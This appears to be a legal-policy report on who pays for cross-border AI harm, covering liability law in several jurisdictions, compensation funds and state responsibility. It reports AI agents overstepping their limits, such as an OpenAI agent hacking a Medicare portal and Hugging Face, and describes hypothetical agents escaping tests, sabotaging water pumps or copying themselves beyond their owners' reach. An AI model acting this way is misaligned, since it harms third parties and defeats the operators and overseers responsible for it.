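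The two governments could use this distinction to improve on Bessent's formula. They might promise that a person will approve any first use of force against the other's ships, aircraft or territory, while leaving each side free to automate its defences once fighting has begun. Both would have to define when a defensive shot counts as a first use of force, and each would want a way to check the other's settings. But the promise would cover the patrol boats, and it would barely restrict either military in the kind of war it is buying the drones for.

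## Who pays when an AI system causes harm across a border?

A person harmed by an AI system can usually sue the companies behind it. But no treaty on AI settles which company should pay, which country's courts should hear the case, or how the victim can collect from a defendant abroad. The European Union has rewritten its law to make such claims easier, while American and Chinese courts mostly apply older rules.

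### Why is it hard to find who is responsible?

Suppose an American company trains a language model, and a company in Singapore builds it into an app that suggests insulin doses. A user photographs her dinner, the app overestimates the carbohydrates, and she injects 20 units instead of the 8 she needed. She collapses and spends four days in hospital.

The model's developer says it never meant the model for medical use. The app maker blames the model. Another firm supplied the food photographs used in training, and the patient had ticked a box promising to check every dose. Perhaps no engineer at these firms could have predicted the error, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions somebody wrote. The companies hold the logs and test results, so the patient has only a screenshot as evidence.

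*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) adds that AI agents can act faster than people can step in. Even the company running an agent may not know what the agent has done. Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own system had broken into Hugging Face (cited in Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*).

### Is there a responsibility gap?

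In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because she knows roughly what it will do and can control it. But a learning machine's behavior changes with experience. It is unfair to blame its maker if she can no longer predict or control what it does, and there is no point in blaming the machine itself. Matthias concluded that people must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover them.

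The law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them. Employers pay for their employees' carelessness, and in many countries a dog's keeper pays for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. In *We don't need to panic about AI*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) makes a similar point about companies, recalling that nobody blamed the computers when network failures left Australians unable to reach the emergency number. Medsker and Virmani point out that when a machine "decides" to delete a database, a human chose its permissions and authorised its use.

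This reply works well for compensation but less well for punishment. A court can order a company to pay for harm that nobody there foresaw, but serious crimes usually require intention or knowledge, so there may be nobody who deserves to go to prison. The gap is therefore probably narrower than Matthias thought.

### What must the victim prove?

Lawyers distinguish three main grounds for making a company pay.

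| Ground | What the victim must prove | How the company can defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The company was careless, and its carelessness caused the harm | It took reasonable care |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The product was as safe as people could expect, or, in some countries, nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
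| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm | Very few defences, such as the victim's own deliberate act |

Fault is the hardest for the patient to prove, because she would have to show what a careful company would have done differently. Under product liability, she can focus on the dose the app recommended.

Porcaro would apply to advanced AI the strictest rule, which American law calls liability for ultrahazardous activities. The classic example is blasting with dynamite, where some risk remains however careful the company is. But American judges also consider how common and how useful an activity is, so they are unlikely to apply the rule to an ordinary chatbot. The rule is a much better fit for testing a hacking agent with its safeguards removed.

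### The European Union: easier proof for injured people

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can sue the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component, which could include an AI model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

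She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The directive also deals with Matthias's problem. Under its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. But a company can usually still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Lawyers will probably argue about how these two rules apply together.

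The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. It doesn't help a hospital that loses income or an applicant rejected by biased software. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these claims by making fault easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Victims whom the product rules don't cover therefore depend on each country's own law.

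### The United States: state courts and many unfinished bills

Injury law in the United States is mostly state law. A victim can usually claim that a company was careless or that its product was defective, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The parties settled before the claims went to trial.

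American claimants have a great advantage because, before trial, their lawyers can demand a company's internal emails and test results and question its engineers under oath. But courts in most states are reluctant to award compensation when carelessness causes only financial loss.

State governments are suing too. At least eight have accused OpenAI of harming children and giving dangerous medical advice through ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California's own suit, filed on 16 November, calls the company a "public nuisance" over the hacking. It asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. Neither remedy would itself compensate the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked.

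California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If a court agrees, developers will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have predicted what an agent did. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That defence may help to show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

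Federal law could still limit these cases. It already bars most state injury claims over medical devices that have passed the strictest federal review. President Trump's task force on state AI laws can challenge them in court, but it cannot abolish a state's injury law. Congress could, and its members have proposals that pull in both directions:

- A bipartisan House draft from June would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
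- Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care but also to override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products and let victims sue on that basis, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
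- The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October, would make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems, as Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, explains.

As far as is known, Congress has not passed any of them. If the House draft became law, an ordinary negligence claim might survive because negligence law is not specific to AI, but a state law making developers strictly liable probably would not.

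### China: is a chatbot a product or a service?

China's Civil Code makes people pay for harm they cause when they are at fault. Producers must pay for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were at fault, and the victim can claim from either the producer or the seller.

The Hangzhou Internet Court had to choose between these rules in a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026. A man had asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented details about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

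The man lost his case because the court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise, as it is not a legal person and the company had not authorised it to make one. The court treated the chatbot as a service, partly because ordinary generated text is not usually highly dangerous, so the man had to prove that the company was at fault. He could not, because the company had warned users that answers could be wrong and had taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy. He also had not shown that the false answer caused him a loss.

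But Chinese companies do not always win under the fault rule. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan after its service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The company had given users no way to complain and no adequate warning about infringement. Neither ruling binds other Chinese courts, though judges often consider earlier cases.

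The patient's chances therefore depend on where she lives.

| | France | California | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best claim | Product liability | Product liability and carelessness together | Product liability, if the court accepts that the app is a product |
| Must she prove carelessness? | No | Only for the second claim, though proving a bad design can require similar evidence | Only if the court treats the app as a service |
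| How can she get the logs? | A court can order disclosure | Her lawyers can demand them before trial | A court can order disclosure, but she has fewer ways to search for evidence |
| Main danger | The company proves that nobody could have discovered the defect | The court decides that software is not a product | The court follows the Hangzhou ruling |

Her case in Shanghai is stronger than that of the student who asked about a campus, because a wrong insulin dose is plainly dangerous and software that recommends doses may count as a medical device. She would probably win in France if she bought the app after the new rules took effect there. In California she might receive the most money, since juries can make large awards, but the result is harder to predict.

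### Who could be sued over the Australian breach?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

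OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. It later apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

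Services Australia could sue OpenAI for the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. An Australian court could probably hear the case and apply Australian law, because the damage happened in Australia. But the agency's loss is mainly financial, and in Australia, too, such losses are hard to recover when they result from carelessness. Patients would have little to claim if nobody saw their records. No such lawsuit had become public by early December.

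In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had them. This would be very hard if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. They include considering options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent that. A similar law for AI would shift the focus from what OpenAI knew to what precautions it took, which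 is much easier to examine.

### Can the winner collect the money?

Suppose Services Australia won A$2 million in compensation from OpenAI in an Australian court. If OpenAI had enough money or property in Australia, the court could enforce its judgment there. Otherwise the agency would have to ask a California court to enforce it. California law generally allows this for compensation if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans "significant penalties" for AI companies. California's courts would not enforce these, because the state's law excludes fines and other penalties.

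Australia's best leverage may therefore be commercial. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) recommends encouraging AI firms to do research and training in Australia to increase the government's leverage over them. A smaller country with fewer customers would have much less leverage.

Foreign victims can also sue in the company's home country, where it is easier to collect damages, but the court may decline to hear the case. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a judge in New York ruled that Indian courts should hear the claims. The Indian government settled for $470 million, which many survivors considered far too little.

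Courts in rival countries can enforce each other's judgments. In 1994 an American-made Robinson helicopter crashed into the Yangtze. The manufacturer persuaded a Californian court that the case belonged in China, then lost there, and an American court later enforced the Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment in a dispute over a share sale. But the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing judgments, so each case depends on local law and the judges' view of the other country's courts.

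The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to make enforcement more predictable. The European Union and the United Kingdom apply it, the United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed. The convention would not help much with a case like Australia's, because it excludes privacy claims and its main rule for injuries requires physical harm and an act in the country where the court sits. A remote agent may harm people in one country while its operator acts entirely in another.

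All these routes depend on the victim knowing whom to sue. Lopez, who runs an institute that campaigns for AI rights, imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server, pays with its own cryptocurrency and no longer has a traceable owner. He accepts that nobody has documented such a case. For now, the more realistic problem is a known owner who is bankrupt or in a country that will not cooperate.

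### What could states agree on?

Common definitions would be the easiest place to start. If one country's "developer" is another's "provider" and both terms leave out the firm that adapted the model, each court may tell a victim that someone else is responsible. Governments could agree on names for these roles without changing how much anyone pays.

A duty to keep logs would help victims more. Once the postponed rules in the EU's AI Act apply, companies that provide or use high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. In the Australian case, OpenAI told the agency about the breach 83 days after it happened, so logs kept for only two months would already have been deleted. Agents also need a traceable identity. Lopez describes the Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project launched in November, which is meant to let people check who is behind an agent, much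 as they can check who runs a website.

Sharing those logs across borders would be harder. American law lets people involved in foreign lawsuits ask a US court for evidence, even from a company that is not a party to the case. Chinese law forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign courts without government approval. A fair agreement might name one authority in each country to answer requests within, say, 60 days, and let an independent expert examine trade secrets privately. China or the United States could still refuse on security grounds, but the agreement could let a court treat a refusal as evidence against the company.

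The two governments could begin by recognizing each other's judgments for bodily injury. Neither defends exporting dangerous products, and the Robinson case shows that their courts can cooperate on this. Defamation and privacy claims would raise disputes over censorship and surveillance, so negotiators would do well to leave them out.

Compulsory insurance already works across borders for cars. Under the Green Card system, which covers more than 40 countries in and around Europe, a person hit by a foreign driver can claim from an office in her own country, which recovers the money from the driver's insurer. Insuring AI is harder because insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and in late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Still, a market has begun to form. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026)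 reports that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance.

The most ambitious option is channelling, which means directing all claims to one party, whoever else contributed to the harm. Under the main nuclear liability conventions, victims claim from the plant's operator rather than from the firm that made a faulty valve. Under the international oil-spill conventions, they claim from the shipowner, who must be insured, and then from a fund that oil importers finance. In both systems that party is liable even if it was not at fault, but only up to a limit. The United States and China each stay outside parts of these arrangements, but both have similar domestic laws.

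### How would a capped claim pay out?

Suppose states required all claims for harm caused by AI agents to be made against the company that runs them. To use invented figures, the company would have to carry $200 million of insurance, and its liability would be capped at that amount. A fund financed by all such companies would then pay up to $600 million more.

| Proven losses | The company's insurer pays | The fund pays | Victims receive |
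|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | 100% |
| $500 million | $200 million | $300 million | 100% |
| $1.6 billion | $200 million | $600 million | 50% |

A clinic that lost $4 million would recover all of it in the first two cases and $2 million in the largest one. The clinic would not have to work out whether the model, the app or the training data was at fault.

States could have the scheme pay injured people before businesses. If $300 million of the largest loss were for injuries, the scheme could pay those claims in full and have $500 million left for the $1.3 billion in business losses. Businesses would then recover about 38% of what they lost.

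If the companies in the scheme had combined yearly revenue of $300 billion, refilling the fund after its largest payment would cost them 0.2% of that revenue. But careful companies would be paying for harm caused by a careless one. To preserve the incentive to be careful, the agreement could remove the limit on a reckless company's liability, so that it would owe the full $1.6 billion and have to repay the fund. The oil conventions have a similar exception, but courts seldom find that a shipowner was reckless enough for it to apply.

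The choice of who pays would affect American and Chinese companies differently. If operators pay, the leading American companies would face most claims over their models, because they mostly run them themselves. Claims over China's downloadable models would go to whoever runs them, perhaps a small clinic in Kenya. Washington might therefore want developers to be liable, while Beijing might prefer that operators are. According to Tanner, the American Medical Association holds that responsibility should rest with whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm. This suggests a compromise in which the operator pays the victim first but can recover the money from a developer who hid a known defect.

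### What do developers object to?

Many developers and their allies fear that liability will slow useful work. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the AI LEAD Act and a related bill would set back American AI and the economy. A company facing unlimited claims might well withhold a medical tool that would save more people than it harmed.

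But if developers aren't liable for accidents, the people harmed have to pay, such as a patient left with a hospital bill. A liability limit backed by insurance also gives companies a cost they can plan for. The United States adopted one for nuclear power in 1957 because private firms were reluctant to build reactors without it. Insurance is a bigger worry for small companies, since a premium that OpenAI could easily afford could put a start-up out of business. Premiums should therefore depend on what a system can do and where it is used, not just on whether it uses AI.

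Developers of open models cannot withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded or see how that person uses it. *The Agents are Escaping* notes that a coalition of technology companies published a letter defending powerful open models in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and points to a contradiction between spreading such models and holding someone liable for agents. The EU's new directive partly addresses this problem. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds the software into a product it sells is still liable. This protects volunteer programmers but does not help a victim if an anonymous user with no insurance runs the model. Unless a shared fund covered such cases, the victim would receive nothing.

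Developers also say they should not pay for criminals' unforeseeable misuse. This is fair if someone bypasses good safeguards in a way that nobody had seen before. The oil conventions likewise excuse a shipowner if an outsider's deliberate sabotage was the sole cause of a spill. The developers' argument is less convincing after the first few attacks, when a careful developer would know about the method and could block it.

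### What do victims' advocates object to?

Advocates for victims mostly dislike caps on liability. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the international compensation scheme had about €172 million for damage that Spanish courts later valued at more than €1.5 billion. The EU's new product liability directive no longer lets member states limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items.

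Unlimited liability is worth little if the company is bankrupt. The patient with the insulin app might prefer a guaranteed payment from a fund to a much larger award against a defunct company in Singapore. This is a persuasive argument for capping the liability of small developers, but not of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which could pay far more than $200 million. A limit that rises with the company's revenue would be fairer, and governments should review it regularly, because no one yet knows how large AI accidents can become.

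The other main complaint is that, even under strict liability, the patient has to prove that the app's advice caused her collapse, and the evidence may be on a server in another country. Supporters of channelling can answer that states could reverse the burden of proof whenever a company has lost its logs or refuses to produce them. That would give companies good reason to keep their logs, even where no regulator was checking.

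Some victims would gain nothing from these arrangements. A fund is much better suited to measurable losses, such as hospital bills and damaged computers, than to the harm done when biased software rejects a job applicant or an AI agent reads someone's private messages. Negotiators could leave such claims to national courts, as the EU has done with its product rules. They should at least ensure that people who accept money from the fund for an injury can still sue at home over other harms.

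## When must a state answer for harm done by AI?

A state must answer for harm done by AI if its soldiers or officials used the system and the harm broke a legal duty the state owed. It does not normally answer for what private companies do, though it may have to answer for failing to stop them. No treaty on AI obliges a state to pay for harm when nobody broke a rule, although a treaty on satellites does so for damage from falling debris.

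### From harm to repair

The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's 34 lawyers to set out and develop international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments regularly rely on them. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) describes the articles on attribution as widely recognised customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Two of the paper's four authors work at Chinese universities and two at European ones, so Chinese and European lawyers can at least start from the same text.

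In the earlier example, a border agency's drone destroyed a farmer's barn in a neighbouring country. The neighbouring country must first show that the conduct was the other state's own, which lawyers call attribution. This is easy, because the agency is part of the state. The neighbouring country must then show a breach of an international obligation. Flying into another country's airspace without permission is such a breach, even if the flight was legal at home.

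The responsible state must then stop the flights if they are continuing and, if circumstances require it, promise not to repeat them. It must also repair the damage in full by restoring what it can, paying for the rest (including lost profits the farmer can prove), and apologising or otherwise acknowledging the wrong if money is not enough.

If the state refuses, the neighbour may take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade concession it owes. These must be proportionate and cannot include force. The neighbour must normally ask for reparation and offer to negotiate first. Chen and colleagues stress that a political accusation alone does not justify countermeasures. A government that retaliates against the wrong state may itself have broken the law.

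### Whose acts count as the state's?

| Case | Is it the state's act? | What if the system goes beyond its orders? |
|---|---|---|
| An army's AI system attacks the wrong ship | Yes | Still the state's act |
| A private company's agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers | No, unless the government adopts the act as its own | Makes no difference |
| A contractor runs a hacking agent for an intelligence service | Yes, if the law gave the contractor public powers, or if the service directed or controlled the operation | Still the state's act if the contractor used public powers; otherwise it depends on how closely the service controlled the operation |

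Armies are the simplest case. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without authorisation. The state answers for this even though the officer disobeyed. The International Law Commission (2001) notes in its commentary that the same rule appears in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces.

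A state's responsibility is less certain when no officer took a specific action. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, points out that the rules on attribution assume human conduct. If an operator supervises a system on paper but cannot influence the result, the harm may not count as the operator's act. Boutin proposes tracing it to other human choices, such as how the system was designed or the decision to use it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) instead treats whatever a state organ does as the state's conduct "irrespective of what executed the individual action". Both approaches normally lead to the same state, so the disagreement usually makes little difference to victims.

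The acts of a private company's AI agent are not the state's, even if the company is large, has government contracts or receives subsidies. Chinese companies have a legal duty to assist intelligence work, but that does not make everything they do an act of China. Someone would have to show that officials directed the particular act.

A government can still become responsible for what private people did if it adopts their acts as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice held that this made it an act of the state. A government that praised a company's accidental hack and kept the stolen files would risk being held responsible in a similar way.

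Contractors are the hardest case. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that this support was not enough to make the United States legally responsible for the rebels' abuses. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", but the International Law Commission's commentary notes that the tribunal was judging the criminal responsibility of individuals, not the responsibility of states. The Court kept its stricter test in 2007.

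Suppose a state's intelligence service pays a firm to have an AI agent copy a foreign ministry's emails, and the agent also shuts down a hospital on the same network. The state is responsible for the theft, which its service ordered. It is probably also responsible for the hospital shutdown if the service's staff were controlling the operation, but perhaps not if they had only paid for the emails. A government that wants to avoid responsibility therefore has some reason not to supervise its contractors or their AI agents.

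### Can a state blame the machine?

A state whose AI system caused a disaster might plead force majeure, arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. The 2001 articles allow this defence when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to comply with the obligation. The defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had assumed the risk, and a state that deploys a system it knows to be unpredictable has arguably done both. Even if the defence succeeds, the state may still have to pay for the damage.

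The argument is more likely to succeed on the question of whether there was a breach. The 2001 articles do not generally require intention or carelessness, but a particular obligation may. The laws of war forbid armies to direct attacks at civilians. If an AI system mistakes a wedding party's cars for a military convoy, the state can say that its officers meant to attack soldiers. The attack would still be the state's act, but it might not break that rule.

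Other duties partly close this gap. Attackers must take feasible precautions to check that a target is military, so an investigator could ask how often the system had misidentified convoys in tests and whether commanders knew. Boutin also argues that a state can be responsible before it deploys a system, if it develops or buys one without making sure the system can comply with the law. The 1977 protocol requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. But according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

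### When must a state stop private people from doing harm?

The 2001 articles cover omissions as well as actions, so a state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm it did not cause, under a duty called due diligence.

The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes drifted into the United States and damaged crops and forests. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury in another state. It also ordered controls on the smelter's emissions.

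Eight years later, the International Court of Justice applied a similar duty to Albania. Mines in the Corfu Channel had damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge and that Albania should have warned the ships. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) draws two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the danger, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm. The case is a useful precedent for AI because Britain won without proving who laid the mines.

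States have extended this duty to computer networks as soft law. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. A second group explained in 2021 that a state knows of such an act if it is aware of the act or has been notified in good faith. The state should then take feasible steps to investigate and stop the act, but it need not monitor all activity on its networks. The UN OEWG, a later working group open to all UN members, reaffirmed these voluntary norms in its final report in 2025.

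### What would this require of a state that hosts an AI developer?

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and begins shutting down water pumps in Brazil. Brazil sends Beijing logs that identify the company. Now that China knows, it would have to find the company, order it to stop the agent and warn Brazil of anything else the agent might do. If officials could have done this within three hours but waited a week, China would answer for its own delay, though not for the escape.

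China's duty to Brazil before the call is less clear. If only actual knowledge counts, a government may choose not to question its companies closely. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, urges the International Law Commission, of which he is a member, to examine what a state "ought to have known". He notes that better technology raises this standard and that a state's capacity should also count. The United States and China, which have the most experts and the largest developers, would therefore have to do more than a small country that only hosts a data centre.

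A host government could require developers to report serious incidents, test dangerous agents before release and be able to shut them down. Luo (2026) suggests overseeing computing power, for example by having cloud companies check who their customers are. These steps would not guarantee safety, but due diligence requires only reasonable effort, so a careful government would not be responsible for an accident it could not have prevented.

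Governments disagree on whether a duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* records that the European Union has issued a common declaration on international law in cyberspace, supported by all its members, that covers due diligence. Japan also considers the duty binding. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, and Britain took a similar view. European and Chinese views also differ, as EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* explains. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025 and discussed its first report on the subject this summer, but it is years from a final text.

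There is also some doubt about whether a state must answer for accidents. The UN norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", and a malfunction in a private company's AI agent may not be one. According to an analysis published by Just Security, an American forum on law and security, the general duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse. This seems right in principle, since the Trail smelter's harm was not intended either.

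*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a stronger duty on human rights. It argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate dangerous AI even when the people at risk live abroad. Courts have held governments responsible for failing to protect people from natural disasters. But the argument is weakest against China and the United States, the two states that matter most, because China has not ratified the UN covenant that protects the right to life and the United States maintains that its duties under the covenant stop at its borders.

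### How did the Soviet Union pay for a fallen satellite?

International law sometimes makes a state pay for harm even if it was careful and broke no rule. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage the object causes on the ground. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the convention.

The best-known claim under it concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. The satellite went into orbit in September 1977 and broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978, scattering debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan (Government of Canada, *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981).

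The Soviet government had not warned Canada. Later that day its ambassador said that parts might fall near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and that any pollution would be insignificant. He offered to send specialists. Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed answers about the reactor, but they did not get useful ones until March and May. In the meantime Canada accepted American help and searched the snow. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some gave off lethal levels of radiation.

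The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 of this. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada left out wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The two governments signed the settlement in Moscow on 2 April 1981.

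Canada thus recovered about half of its claim and a little over a fifth of what it had spent. The settlement did not mention the convention or expressly admit liability. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* therefore questions whether the two governments actually applied it. But the convention probably helped Canada, because Canadian diplomats did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless and could threaten to take the claim to a commission. The Soviet Union paid within about three years of the accident, despite the Cold War.

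### What are the 2006 principles on sharing losses?

Canada had also argued that absolute liability was a general principle for all very dangerous activities, not just spaceflight. Governments have never accepted this. In 2006 the International Law Commission chose a more modest approach in its principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. These are recommendations, and they mostly shift the cost to the business that caused the harm:

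- Each state should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims, including those abroad.
- The operator, meaning whoever controlled the activity at the time, should be liable without proof of fault.
- Operators should carry insurance or other financial security, and industries should set up funds where appropriate.
- If this money runs out, the state should make sure that more is available.
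- The state where the accident began should promptly notify others that may suffer, and foreign victims should have the same access to its courts as its own citizens.

The principles' main attraction for AI is that the victim need not accuse a government of anything. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that national liability systems increasingly fall short when AI causes harm across borders, and outlines a global compensation scheme. The principles are less ambitious than that scheme, since each government could carry them out through its own law. But the Commission had physical harm in mind, such as a chemical spill, so its principles would fit an AI system that causes an explosion at a refinery much better than one that steals medical records or ruins a company's reputation.

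### Does the satellite analogy work for AI?

The comparison holds in some ways. People under a satellite's path did not choose the risk, benefit little from the satellite and cannot inspect it. People harmed by a foreign AI agent are often in the same position. The launching state also knows more about the danger than anyone else, as Canada found when its questions went unanswered.

But Canada could easily prove where the debris came from. The United Nations had a record of the satellite's launch, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet representatives admitted that the debris was theirs. An AI agent may leave no such evidence. It can run on rented servers in several countries, and criminals can copy a model or use someone else's to hide their identity.

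Even when everyone knows which system was involved, it can be hard to say what caused the harm. Imagine that an American company trains a model, an Indian firm adapts it, and a customer in Brazil runs it as an agent on a server in Ireland. The agent corrupts a shipping schedule in Rotterdam, and a delivery of insulin arrives in Ghana too late. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes two tests. Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened "but for" the conduct. Almost everyone in the chain meets that test, including the clerk in Rotterdam who didn't check the schedule. Legal causation requires a link direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility, and reasonable judges could disagree about who meets that test.

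A treaty could avoid some of this by naming the responsible state in advance. Under the Space Liability Convention, launching states include the one that pays for a launch and the one whose territory the rocket leaves from, and a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. An AI treaty might name the states where the developer and the operator are based. The United States and China would probably resist this. States risked little by accepting absolute liability for satellites, which seldom hurt anyone on the ground, but people use AI systems billions of times a day, so claims could be far more frequent.

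### Who is guilty when an autonomous weapon kills civilians?

State responsibility leads to apologies and payments rather than prison, and the 2001 articles on state responsibility leave individual guilt to other rules. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States, China, Russia and India have not joined, most war crimes require intent and knowledge. An officer who uses an autonomous weapon to massacre villagers is plainly guilty, but one whose weapon unexpectedly attacks a school bus probably is not.

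Prosecutors can sometimes turn to command responsibility, under which a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But a machine cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime for her to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system acting at machine speed may cause harm before she has any warning. She may also have authorised its use long before the attack, which makes it easier to argue that she knew nothing about it.

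In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons are unethical because no one can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned that the system might choose its own targets, that the commanding officer cannot control or predict its choices, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who can decide to kill but cannot bear full responsibility for it.

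One reply is that the officer is responsible for taking the risk. If she sent the weapon into a crowded town knowing that it misidentified one vehicle in fifty, we can blame her for recklessness without claiming that she chose the victim. The same argument doesn't apply to an officer who was careful.

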